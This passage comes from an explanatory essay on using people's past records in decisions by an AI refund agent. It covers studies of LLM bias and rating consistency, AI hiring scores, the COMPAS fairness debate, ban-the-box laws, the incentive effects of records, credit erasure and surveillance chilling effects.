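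Krzemińska and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange had three models rate callers in call-center conversations on 213 measures of their emotions and other states. They then checked whether each model repeated its own ratings and whether the models agreed with one another. Only 31 measures met their standard. Some of the unreliable ones became stable when averaged over many conversations, so a company could use them to learn about its callers in general, but averaging doesn't help an individual caller whom the model has misread.

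A model's agreement with people about someone's character can also be misleading, because the model may attribute different motives to that person. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave five models a story about a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it, and compared their answers with those of two groups of people from an earlier study. The models mostly agreed with people about which choices reflected well on the physician's character. Unlike people, though, every model thought that reporting the fraud showed a greater wish to help others. The models also mostly didn't share people's view that the physician who reported the fraud was more hostile than the one who kept quiet.

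A marketplace might check its refund agent by comparing the agent's rulings with those of experienced staff. But if the agent and the staff reach the same rulings for different reasons, they could disagree on an unusual case, such as a customer who files many complaints because she is very careful. The marketplace would need to test such cases separately.

### Bad luck for some people and bad character for others

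Whether a decision-maker infers a trait from someone's acts depends on how it explains those acts. A customer who reports two broken kettles may be dishonest, or she may have a careless courier. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models explain the same event differently for different people. They wrote 140,000 prompts in which someone succeeds or fails at something, such as a programming class, and varied the person's name, gender, nationality, race and religion. The models chose effort, ability, task difficulty or luck as the explanation.

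Raj and colleagues scored how a model explains an outcome by adding the probabilities it gave to effort and ability, then subtracting those it gave to difficulty and luck. A high score for a failure means the model attributes it to the person. They found differences between groups in all three main models they tested, and concluded that marginalized groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure. Some of their detailed results don't fit that pattern. The models often blamed French, German and Japanese people for their own failures, for example, and credited or blamed Asian and Hispanic women more than men from the same groups. The smallest model also tended to give higher probabilities to luck and difficulty, while the two larger ones tended to give higher probabilities to effort and ability. Switching models could therefore change how a company's agent explains the same lost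 parcel.

These prompts were about success and failure at ordinary tasks, not fraud, but small differences of this kind could matter in a refund dispute. If an agent gave a flag its correct likelihood ratio of 6 for one customer but only 3 for another, because it was readier to blame the courier in the second case, it would put the chance of fraud at 24% for the first customer and 14% for the second. Neither customer's background would appear in the agent's log.

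In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models decide 500 invented criminal cases while playing jurors with different backgrounds and political views, for a total of 432,000 decisions. Given the same evidence, the simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants whose background was opposed to their own and more lenient toward those who resembled them. But because the models were playing assigned roles, some of the harshness may reflect the models' predictions of what such a juror would do, and an agent without a role might behave differently.

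Wu varied the defendant's background and courtroom statement, but not his criminal record. Adding a conviction to half of the cases would make the experiment a version of Lloyd-Bostock's with thousands of decisions in each group instead of about 35.

### The same CV with different scores

An agent can also be unfair to someone by chance. For *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms that use AI to score applicants. It created ten identical job listings and sent the same CV to each of them under ten test names. On Talenteria, identical applications scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for a legal job and from 1.9 to 3.3 for a technical job. The other platform, Manatal, was more consistent and gave eight of the ten technical applicants the same score.

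Privacy International then set a pass mark of 6 on Talenteria, and two of the identical legal applicants fell below it. The platform should have rejected both but left them unsorted, along with another applicant who had scored 7. It also rejected two technical applicants who scored 2.83, but not others with the same score. In a separate test, the same scripted answers in a video interview received scores from 4.9 to 6.0.

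Talenteria (2026) acknowledged in its reply that AI scores can vary, but noted that qualified human reviewers also sometimes disagree about the same CV. It has since moved to a newer OpenAI model and now lets recruiters replace the score with their own. Privacy International used free trial accounts, and the platforms were scoring qualifications, not past misconduct. Still, a refund agent that scores a customer's file could vary in the same way, and a customer harmed by that variation would have no way to find out.

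Random variation of this kind is fairly easy to reduce. If the runs are independent, averaging nine cuts it to a third. But averaging doesn't reduce errors that the model makes every time, like those in the interview study by Zhu and colleagues.

### How to test a refund agent

Most of these errors would show up in tests that a marketplace could run before it let an agent see anybody's record. The developer takes a set of realistic disputes, changes one thing at a time and asks for the probability of fraud:

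| What the developer changes | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The strength of the other evidence | Multiply the odds by about the same amount for a flag each time |
| The age, similarity or status of the old dispute | Give less weight to old, unrelated or unconfirmed entries |
| The number of confirmed frauds in the file | Never become more trusting as the number rises |
| The customer's name | Give the same estimate |
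| A note in place of the original messages | Give about the same estimate |
| Nothing at all | Give nearly the same estimate on every run |

The first row needs some arithmetic. If the flag's likelihood ratio is 6, it should raise an estimate of 5% to 24%, one of 50% to 86%, and one of 80% to 96%. These increases look very different, but each multiplies the odds by six. An agent that always added 19 points would be right about the first claim and wrong about the others. (The rule assumes that the flag and the other evidence are independent. If an earlier dispute was the reason the courier took a photograph, say, the agent has to allow for the connection.)

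The developer should also ask the agent to describe what it can see in the photograph of the kettle, once with the file and once without it. What the picture shows doesn't depend on who sent it, so a change in the description would mean that the file is affecting how the agent reads the evidence. The test shouldn't ask how likely the picture is to be fake, because the file could reasonably change that estimate.

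Another test checks whether the agent requires less proof against people with records, as Eisenberg and Hans suspected real jurors do. The developer takes claims that the agent rated equally likely to be fraudulent and compares how often it refuses flagged customers and other customers. If it refuses the flagged customers more often, it is punishing them for the old dispute. In the trust games, the models' decisions didn't match their forecasts, which suggests that this test is worth running even when an agent's estimates look good.

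An agent could pass all these tests and still have the wrong likelihood ratio, because the tests check only whether its reasoning is consistent. To check the ratio itself, the marketplace has to inspect real kettles. If the agent says that 24% of flagged claims are fraudulent, the marketplace would need to inspect roughly 440 flagged claims to check that figure to within about four percentage points. Only one claim in sixteen comes from a flagged customer, so if it picked claims completely at random, it would have to inspect about 7,000. It could inspect fewer by choosing a larger share of the flagged claims, provided it corrected for this when comparing them with the rest. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model behind the agent, a change Talenteria made within months of Privacy International's investigation.

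## Who bears the errors when records are used or hidden

A refund agent could pass all of these tests on average and still make far more mistakes about some groups of customers than about others. One reason is that people who behave alike can have different records.

### The same speed and different records

Speeding tickets in Florida are a well-measured example. Drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft use a phone app that reports their position every ten seconds, so researchers can calculate their speed whether or not police were watching. In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) matched this data for 222,838 drivers to Florida's speeding-ticket records. Police were 24% to 33% more likely to ticket a minority driver than a white driver going the same speed, and minority drivers paid 23% to 34% more in fines.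 The researchers found no evidence that differences in accidents or repeat offenses could explain the gap.

A study of Lyft drivers in Florida found that police ticketed minority drivers more often for the same speeding. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago notes in its summary of the research that insurers usually raise a driver's rates after a speeding ticket. So an insurer that never asks about race would still charge minority drivers more, on average, for the same driving. The institute adds that the results may not hold for other drivers or other states.

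Refund records could diverge in the same way without anybody being prejudiced. Suppose couriers lose more parcels in one neighborhood and the marketplace blames the customers, so that 10% of honest claimants there have a flag instead of 5%. Fraud is no more common there than elsewhere, and 30% of fraudulent claimants have a flag, as before. The flag's likelihood ratio in that neighborhood is 3, so a flag raises the probability of fraud to 14%. An agent that used the sitewide ratio of 6 would estimate that probability at 24% for every flagged customer there, and honest claimants there would be twice as likely to have a flag as those elsewhere.

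Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes this problem from one that is harder to fix. Injustice can make data wrong, as when biased managers give women lower ratings for equally good work, but it can also cause the facts that accurate data describe. She imagines a man named Darnell who earns less than he should because employers discriminate against Black applicants. If he falls behind on his bills as a result, his credit file will be bad but accurate. Inspecting a random sample of claims would expose the mistaken flags in the neighborhood with careless couriers, but checking Darnell's file would not improve it.

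### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about unequal errors concerns the COMPAS risk tool. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their new arrests over the next two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above "low" as a prediction of another arrest. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had scored 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones above "low". Among those with a new arrest, it had scored 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones "low".

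Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher score meant much the same thing for everyone. ProPublica's own figures support this, since police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants with higher scores and 59% of the white ones. Each side had correct numbers but used a different definition of fairness, and mathematicians soon showed that a tool usually can't satisfy both.

An invented example shows why. A tool gives defendants one of two scores. Police will arrest 60% of the people with a high score again, and 20% of those with a low one, whichever group they belong to. A score that means the same thing in every group in this way is calibrated. The base rate of another arrest is 40% in group A and 30% in group B, and each group has 1,000 people:

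| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, another arrest | 300 | 150 |
| High score, no other arrest | 200 | 100 |
| Low score, another arrest | 100 | 150 |
| Low score, no other arrest | 400 | 600 |

Of the 600 people in group A who are not later arrested, 200 (33%) have a high score, compared with 100 of 700 (14%) in group B. The tool also misses 25% of the future arrests in group A and 50% of those in group B. ProPublica found the same pattern, and it appears here even though high scores are wrong 40% of the time in both groups. A calibrated tool has to give more high scores to the group with more arrests, so more people in that group wrongly receive one.

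Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, puts this in a formula. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of high-scoring people whom police arrest again, and *m* the share of future arrests that the tool misses. Then the share of harmless people who get a high score is:

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If 40% of group A reoffend, 60% of those flagged as high risk reoffend, and the tool misses 25% of reoffenders, then it wrongly flags 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or 33%, of the people who don't reoffend. If another group has a different reoffending rate, but its flags are right equally often and the tool misses the same share of its reoffenders, the share of people wrongly flagged must also differ. In the Broward County data, the reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

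Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a more general version for tools with any number of scores. Their three conditions are calibration, the same average score in both groups for people who do not reoffend, and the same average score in both groups for people who do. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and a tool that comes close to meeting them must be close to one of those cases. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it would still hold if a panel of thoughtful judges replaced COMPAS.

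Equalizing one error rate across groups can raise another. Chouldechova calculates that if COMPAS lowered its false alarm rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, and a high score meant the same chance of later arrest for both groups, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested, instead of 28%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the scores mean slightly different things, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group. But then two people with the same score could be treated differently because of their race, which American law rarely permits.

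The theorem concerns how often errors happen, not how much harm each one does, so it limits a marketplace less than it seems to. Chouldechova shows that if a high score adds a fixed penalty, the average harm to innocent people is their false alarm rate times that penalty. With a penalty of 12 extra months in jail, innocent people in group A would serve an average of four extra months and those in group B 1.7. If a high score only means that a customer has to send back a kettle, the ratio between the groups is the same but the injustice is much smaller. Better evidence also helps by reducing the number of errors.

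### What the COMPAS figures leave out

The data count arrests, which miss many crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If officers watch one group more closely, even a tool calibrated on arrests exaggerates the difference in crime between groups, which would weaken Northpointe's defense.

ProPublica's file also contained an error that inflated the number of people arrested again. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the two-year rate at 36.2%, compared with ProPublica's 45.1%. The correction barely changes the rates of false alarms and missed arrests, so it doesn't settle the dispute. It does make the tool's overall accuracy less impressive, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 64% of the time, nearly as often as COMPAS.

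Criminal history does not explain the whole racial gap. Among defendants with no later arrest, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as great for Black defendants as for white ones. When Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, the current charge and the number of earlier offenses, the ratio fell to 1.72. Removing the criminal record from such a tool would probably shrink the gap without closing it.

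### Compounding an earlier wrong

Statistics can't determine which errors a company should care about most. Hellman offers a moral reason to worry about accurate records like Darnell's. Her main example is Amy, whose partner abuses her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that sets its prices by risk will charge Amy more, adding a financial cost to the abuse she has already suffered.

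Hellman calls this compounding injustice. A decision-maker compounds an injustice by treating it, or its direct effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the victim worse off. She holds that this always counts against the decision, though other reasons can outweigh it. For example, you may leave an abusive partner even if he behaves that way because he was abused himself. In hiring and lending, she accepts that her principle may tip only close cases. In Amy's case she thinks it is decisive. An insurer that followed the principle while its rivals did not would lose customers to them, so she suggests that a law may have to bind all insurers.

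The principle gives the marketplace some reason to be more lenient about refunds with a flagged customer whose late payments and disputes began with discrimination, even if the flag is perfectly informative. The agent will rarely know this history. Hellman argues that a good reason to suspect injustice is enough. She adds that a weaker suspicion should count for less, but this doesn't tell a developer what number to assign to it.

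In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that the examples rest on a different duty, which is not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off. Suppose two customers are equally badly off because of discrimination, but only one has a flag that discrimination caused. Hellman's principle gives the marketplace a particular reason to be lenient with that customer, while Lippert-Rasmussen's duty gives it the same reason to be lenient with both. His duty would be easier for a company to follow, because nobody has to trace where each flag came from. But it would give the company just as much reason for leniency if the evidence were a doctored photograph, so it doesn't make records a special problem.

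### Would the record still predict in a fairer society?

In *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025), Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, the philosophers who earlier distinguished diagnostic from predictive evidence, compare two systems for deciding where to send police patrols. One uses maps of past crime, and the other uses cameras spread evenly across the city to find crimes in progress. In a segregated city, both send more officers to minority neighborhoods, so more innocent residents there have bad encounters with the police. Hellman's principle counts against both systems, but Loi and colleagues find the cameras less unfair, privacy aside.

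They argue that a camera would still show who committed a crime if society were just, but the crime map would be of little use, because crime clusters in those neighborhoods largely as a result of segregation and decades of neglect. They propose a test: work out why a piece of evidence predicts the outcome, imagine a similar world without any injustice that is part of the explanation, and ask whether the evidence would still be informative there. If it wouldn't, people should be more cautious about using it to punish anyone. Some crime maps pass this test. Pickpockets would work in crowded train stations in any society, so a record of thefts at a station is fair evidence of where to expect the next one.

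Whether prior convictions pass the test depends on why they predict new crimes. Loi and colleagues give two reasons they may fail. People with convictions often still live under the unjust pressures that led to their first offense, and discriminatory policing affects who gets convicted. Loi and colleagues write that without racial discrimination, the link between old convictions and new crimes "could well disappear". They have similar doubts about COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment. A tool that used only facts about the case itself, such as how serious the offense was or whether the defendant made credible threats, could pass.

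Evidence that fails the test can still be used to help people. Loi and colleagues think that if injustice explains a neighborhood's higher crime, this is a further reason to use the crime map to direct help there, such as better street lighting or mediation between neighbors. Likewise, a marketplace that gets many lost-parcel claims from one building could offer its residents a free parcel locker before it starts refusing them refunds.

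Loi and colleagues argue that reasonable confidence about what a just society would be like is enough, even if nobody can know for sure, and that some cases are easy. In such a society, witnesses would still recognize people they had seen, but lenders probably couldn't learn much from a postal code about who repays loans. Prior misconduct is a harder case. In Isabel Thielmann's experiments, people who lied tended to lie again, although everyone faced the same temptation and no police were involved. This suggests that a record of dishonesty would be informative in a fair society too, though perhaps less than it is now.

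If so, the test needs a way to deal with degrees. Suppose the refund flag's likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 4 in a world without injustice. The agent could use 4, which gives a flagged claim a 17% chance of being fraudulent, but the actual chance would still be 24%. In refund disputes, the marketplace and its other customers would bear the cost of that underestimate, and they can probably afford it. With violent crime, the person harmed could be the next victim, who may well live in the same neglected neighborhood. Loi and colleagues ask only for more caution with evidence that fails the test, so their principle can accommodate this, but it doesn't specify how much harm to accept for the sake of that caution.

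### Stereotypes in the jury room

In *Character Evidence as a Conduit for Implicit Bias* (2023), Bavli argues that evidence of a defendant's past also brings jurors' stereotypes into the verdict. A juror first forms a view of the defendant's character by combining what she has heard about his earlier acts with her impressions of people who look and talk like him. She then combines that view with the other evidence. Her stereotypes have comparatively little influence if the only question is whether he was at the scene. They have more once the court invites her to consider what sort of person he is, because she has been forming an opinion on that since the trial began.

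In the model, people weigh a prior belief and new evidence by how precise each one is. Suppose a juror rates a defendant's dishonesty from 0 to 10, and would give a 7 based on her stereotype alone and a 3 based on the defendant's past acts alone. If the acts are three times as precise as the stereotype, she settles on 4 (three quarters of 3 plus one quarter of 7). If the two are equally precise, she settles on 5. A vague record therefore leaves more room for prejudice than a detailed one, which is another argument against letting an agent see only the word "suspicious".

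Bavli supports the model with psychological research but did not run an experiment of his own. The model fits well with Macleod's finding that race influenced mock jurors who knew only of an unspecified conviction. Language models may have a similar weakness, since they sometimes explain the same failure differently depending on the person's group.

Goode, by contrast, thinks that hiding a record leaves jurors to judge by appearances. He and Bavli could each be right about some people, because a record may prompt one juror to think about character while its absence leaves another to guess. Finding out which effect is larger in a given setting requires data, and American hiring laws have provided some.

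### Banning the box

Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which forbid employers to ask about criminal records on the application form. (Applicants tick the box if they have a conviction.) Employers can usually still check later. The laws are meant to help people with records, and because a disproportionate number of Black men have one, supporters also hoped to narrow the racial gap in employment.

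In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested whether employers would start guessing who had a criminal record once the law barred them from asking on job applications. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men for entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City, some before the laws there took effect in 2015 and some after. Some of the applicants had a conviction, and their names suggested that they were Black or white. They then counted how many employers called back.

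Employers who could ask about criminal records called back 8.2% of applicants with a record and 13.4% of those without, according to *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by the research center J-PAL. After "ban the box" laws removed the question from job applications, the gap in callbacks between white and Black applicants grew from 7% to 45%, according to early results reported in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Study Finds Employer Bias Increased After ‘Ban-the-Box’*.

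Agan and Starr attribute this to employers assuming, once they could no longer see records, that Black applicants were more likely to have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 Black applicants and 100 of 1,000 white applicants have a record. An employer who can ask about records can reject those 400 people and nobody else. An employer who can't ask, and goes by race instead, may reject some of the 700 Black applicants who have no record and could previously have shown it, while white applicants who do have a record benefit.

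Without applicants' criminal records, the employers relied on a racial stereotype and ignored better evidence on the form. Some of the fictitious applicants had a GED, a certificate for people who left high school early, instead of a diploma. J-PAL notes that a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, yet having one made no difference to callbacks.

Because a callback doesn't always lead to a job, economists have also compared employment before and after the laws. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen used a national survey to compare places that adopted the laws at different times, and found that young Black men without college degrees became 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job. The Washington Examiner's *‘Ban the Box’ Can Increase Racial Discrimination* reports that an early version of their study also found a decline for Hispanic men. It also describes contrary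 findings by Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger, who concluded that the laws helped Black workers with few qualifications and probably hurt women, who are less likely to have convictions.

Later work has made the effect on jobs look less certain. Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected mistakes in how Doleac and Hansen had coded some of the laws. The result held up in the original survey, but a much larger one showed no clear effect. Terry-Ann Craigie found that the laws made people with convictions more likely to get public-sector jobs, and did not find that young minority men lost out. It is also unclear how much the laws help people with records. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?* describes an early consensus that the laws help them, but Evan Rose found that a Seattle law made almost no difference to their employment.

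The field experiment is still good evidence about an employer's first reaction, because Agan and Starr controlled what each application said. The employment studies have to separate the effect of a law from everything else happening in the places that passed it. Agan and Starr conclude that banning the box alone is counterproductive as a way to reduce racial disparity. They suggest combining it with stronger enforcement of laws against racial discrimination, or with tax credits for employers who hire people with records.

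When records are hidden from an AI agent, the main concern is what the agent can still see. Employers who no longer saw convictions still saw applicants' names. A developer can remove names too, which is difficult for an employer who will soon meet the applicant, but an address or writing style may still suggest which group someone belongs to. Anyone who hides records from an agent should therefore test whether doing so improves or worsens its treatment of different groups.

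### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the United States, people who think hiring software makes unfair errors about their group can sue for discrimination. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley first sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

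In June 2026, a federal judge refused Workday's request to dismiss claims in the case (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The company had apparently argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* describes the judge's reply that this position would perversely expose a California company to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world. At the start of July 2026, the claims could proceed, but the court hadn't decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

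*Mobley* concerns discrimination by age, race and disability, but it could also matter to people with records. American employment law can forbid a practice that harms one race more than others, even unintentionally, unless the employer shows a business necessity for it. If software rejected applicants because of old arrests, and police had arrested people of one race more often for the same conduct, those applicants might have a similar claim. But an applicant whose record is merely wrong or out of date, and who can't show such a pattern, would have to rely on rules about accuracy and notice like those in the Eightfold suit.

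## What record-based decisions do to people's behavior

People who know they will be judged on their record may change their behavior before anyone makes a decision about them. A customer may stay honest to keep her record clean, or stop trying to be honest once it is bad. She may also avoid innocent things, like complaining about a broken kettle, because they could look suspicious later.

### Whether honesty pays

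In *Character Evidence and the Object of Trial* (2001), the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico defends the American ban on character evidence with an argument that holds even if jurors weigh records correctly. He says trials exist mainly to influence what people do outside court, and a verdict can do this only if it depends on what the defendant did. A burglar who stays home leaves no fingerprints on the safe, so fingerprint evidence gives him a reason to stay home. His old conviction is on file whether or not he breaks in again, so it gives him no reason to obey the law, even if it helps the jury reach the right verdict.

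Suppose the refund agent also handles returns, and a customer no longer wants her new $30 kettle. She can send it back, or she can put her old kettle in the box and sell the new one for $15. The agent decides from the parcel's weight and a photograph, and the marketplace never sends a parcel back. If her record is clean, the agent refuses 80% of dishonest returns and 10% of honest ones. If her record is bad, it refuses 98% and 60%. (These figures are invented.)

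Swapping the kettles raises the chance of a refusal by 70 percentage points for a customer with a clean record, but by only 38 points for one with a bad record. On average, each choice is worth:

| What she does | Clean record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the new kettle | $27.00 | $12.00 |
| Returns the old kettle and sells the new one | $21.00 | $15.60 |
| Sells the new kettle and returns nothing | $15.00 | $15.00 |

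She does best by being honest if her record is clean, but by cheating if it is bad, even though the agent then treats her more harshly. If her record is bad and she would never cheat, her best option is to sell the kettle instead of asking for a refund.

A bad record makes the agent refuse an extra 18 of every 100 dishonest returns and an extra 50 of every 100 honest ones, so honest customers are nearly three times as likely as cheats to send a return that the agent refuses only because of the record. The weight and photograph of such a return suggest honesty, but the record outweighs them. Refusing these returns could still minimize immediate losses if enough customers with bad records were cheats. An agent that minimizes its losses one return at a time can therefore weaken customers' financial incentive to be honest.

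A bad record can also give a customer more reason to be honest. Suppose a more trusting agent refuses 30% of dishonest returns and 1% of honest ones from customers with clean records, and 70% of dishonest returns and 10% of honest ones from customers with bad records. The gap between the two refusal rates then grows from 29 percentage points to 60, because a bad record mostly leads the agent to refuse returns that already looked dishonest.

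Schrag and Scotchmer (1994) argue in *Crime and Prejudice* that jurors who mind convicting an innocent person at least as much as acquitting a guilty one will acquit more often than is best for deterring crime. They also argue that jurors prejudiced against habitual criminals mind wrongful convictions less, and may convict so freely that punishment deters less. It seems to follow that a little prejudice could improve deterrence by correcting the leniency, which is a problem for anyone who defends the ban on character evidence solely because of its effect on incentives.

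This suggests a limit on the agent that a developer could test. The agent would let the record tip a decision only if the evidence about this return already pointed toward cheating. The critics Fisher mentions propose a similar rule for trials.

The argument also depends on honest people having to face the decision. A customer who has received a good kettle and wants to keep it might consider claiming that it arrived cracked. If she is honest, she makes no claim, and the agent can't wrongly refuse her anything. If she lies, she can expect $6 with a clean record and 60 cents with a bad one, so a bad record here only makes lying less attractive. Sanchirico's argument is stronger in criminal law, because an innocent person can't choose to stay out of it and may be arrested for something another person did.

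Posner points out that if people with records are easy to convict, the law could also deter everyone else less. Prosecutors with limited budgets would pursue the easy cases and neglect first offenders. Similarly, a fraud team that earns credit for each ban would be tempted to pursue flagged customers and neglect fraud by others.

Posner gave less weight to another objection to hiding records, which he considered unrealistic. It holds that a rational juror who can't see a defendant's record will assume an average one, and so be too lenient with habitual offenders and too harsh with first offenders. Lloyd-Bostock's later study partly supports him, since the magistrates in it mostly suspected a record but did not rate guilt any higher.

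### What a clean record is worth

Records also deter people from cheating for the first time. On each return in the example, the best choice is worth $27 to a customer with a clean record and $15.60 to one with a bad record, so a bad record costs a customer $11.40 per return. If any refusal permanently gives her a bad record and she expects to make five more returns, that record costs her up to $57. Swapping the kettles makes a refusal 70 percentage points more likely, so it costs her up to $40 in the future, on top of the $6 she gives up on this return.

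The threat of losing future earnings gives a seller a strong reason not to cheat, which is part of why seller ratings are useful. But the threat weakens as she has fewer future earnings to lose, and once her record is bad, she no longer has a good reputation to protect.

Bad luck alone can also give an honest customer a record that makes cheating worthwhile. The agent refuses 10% of honest returns from customers with clean records, so an honest customer has a 65% chance of at least one refusal in ten returns. If every refusal left a permanent mark, most of the marketplace's loyal, honest customers would eventually have such a record.

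Customers with bad records would have more reason to be honest if they could earn back a clean one. Such a customer gives up $3.60 by returning the new kettle instead of the old one. If one return that passed a later inspection cleared her record, she would gain $11.40 on every return after that, so honesty would be worth the $3.60 even if she expected to make only one more return afterward.

### When lenders have to forget

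Credit files are a good place to study what happens when records disappear, because the law requires defaults to be removed after a fixed period. *Bankruptcy: Is It Enough to Forgive or Must We Also Forget?*, by Ronel Elul and Piero Gottardi, models the effects on borrowers. In the model, forgetting defaults makes borrowers less careful because the consequences of defaulting are milder. But it also gives people who have defaulted cheaper credit and a reputation to protect, so they have more reason to try to repay. Elul and Gottardi identify conditions under which forgetting does more good than harm. They argue that a government has to impose it because lenders won't choose it themselves.

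The evidence on how people behave after a fresh start is less encouraging. David Musto studied Americans whose bankruptcies dropped off their credit files after ten years. Their credit scores jumped, and banks gave them more cards with higher limits. They later defaulted more often than their pre-deletion scores had predicted. If the fresh start made them more careful, the added care didn't offset the extra borrowing and the information lenders had lost.

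Erasing records also affects people who never had a bad one. In 2012, Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, 21% of its adults. Andres Liberman and colleagues estimated how the change affected how risky each borrower looked to lenders. People who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more, and people who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. The people who looked riskier included poorer people who had never defaulted but had short credit histories, because lenders could no longer easily tell them from people who had defaulted. The same thing happened to Black job applicants without convictions when employers stopped seeing criminal records.

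Researchers disagree about how much harm an old entry does outside the credit market. Marieke Bos, Emily Breza and Liberman found that one more year of bad credit information cut employment among Swedish pawnshop borrowers by three percentage points. Will Dobbie and colleagues found that Americans borrowed more when a bankruptcy flag came off their files, but their employment and earnings did not change. The Swedish borrowers were in a more precarious position than most, which may explain part of the difference.

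For the refund marketplace, this work supports erasing entries that often result from mistakes or bad luck, and entries that no longer predict much, as eventually happens with old arrests. Erasure is also more useful when customers have years of purchases ahead, because they again have a reputation to protect. Keeping an entry makes more sense if it records a proven, deliberate fraud and another would be costly. The marketplace also has to consider honest newcomers, who can't show that they are different from a cheat whose record it has just erased.

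All of these incentives require people to know that their records count, so a secret trust score can't deter anyone. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026), OpenAI may warn people who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material, temporarily suspend their accounts, and permanently ban those who keep asking. The harm is grave enough that a company might reasonably ban people at once, but a warning tells users that another attempt will bring a harsher penalty.

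### Reading less about terrorism

A chilling effect is most likely when people know that someone keeps a record but don't know what will count against them. The best-known evidence for one comes from June 2013, when newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, that revealed how much internet traffic the government could collect. Reading an encyclopedia was still legal, so a change in what people read would suggest that they were afraid of being watched.

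Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the articles using a list of terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell about 19%, from about 2.78 million before the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance to 2.25 million after them. In a regression that accounted for the existing trend, the estimated immediate drop was 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May 2013.

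The regression's figure is almost twice the difference between the averages because it measures the drop from a rising trend. This makes it sensitive to what people were reading about that spring. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures. The two most extreme months in the data, November 2012 and July 2014, were both months of war in Gaza, which also suggests that the news drives much of this traffic.

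Penney could not use a true control group because online surveillance potentially affected everybody. He compared the articles with others, including Wikipedia's most popular ones, and accounted for overall traffic. He also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew that the government was monitoring them. Their answers averaged 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which was higher than for his other questions about privacy but still on the unlikely side of the midpoint.

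Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, had already looked for the same effect in Google searches. They collected data on 282 search terms in eleven countries and had people rate how sensitive each term was. Searches fell for terms that the raters thought might get someone into trouble with the US government. Tucker saw reasons to expect no change. One reason, which she mentions in a letter included in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, is that the revelations may have been of limited interest to most people.

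The average drop in the Google data was smaller than the one on Wikipedia. Google publishes search volumes as scaled scores from a sample, while Wikipedia publishes counts of every visit, so Penney's data are more precise. His data also cover a longer period, which matters because the main disagreement is about how long the effect lasts. He describes a study by Sören Preibusch, who tracked Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, and found that people took more care of their privacy straight after the disclosures but that this faded quickly. Penney, however, found no significant change in the trend after the initial drop, and his graph suggests that readership stayed lower for more than a few weeks.

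In an experiment, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that people behaved differently when embarrassing information about them might appear online. But the participants had some choice about taking that risk, so the more cautious ones may have avoided it.

Surveys suggest most people didn't change their behavior. Among Americans who knew about the surveillance programs, 17% told the Pew Research Center they had changed how they used search engines, and 18% said they had changed how they used email. These figures are rough because people may exaggerate their caution or forget what they didn't look up. Overall, the evidence supports a modest effect on some topics but doesn't show whether it lasted weeks or years.

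### Chats that led to a ban or a police report

An AI assistant gives its users more reason for caution than Wikipedia does, because it reads what they write and its developer can act on those messages. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI uses software to flag conversations in which someone seems to be planning to harm others, and human reviewers can report an imminent threat to the police.

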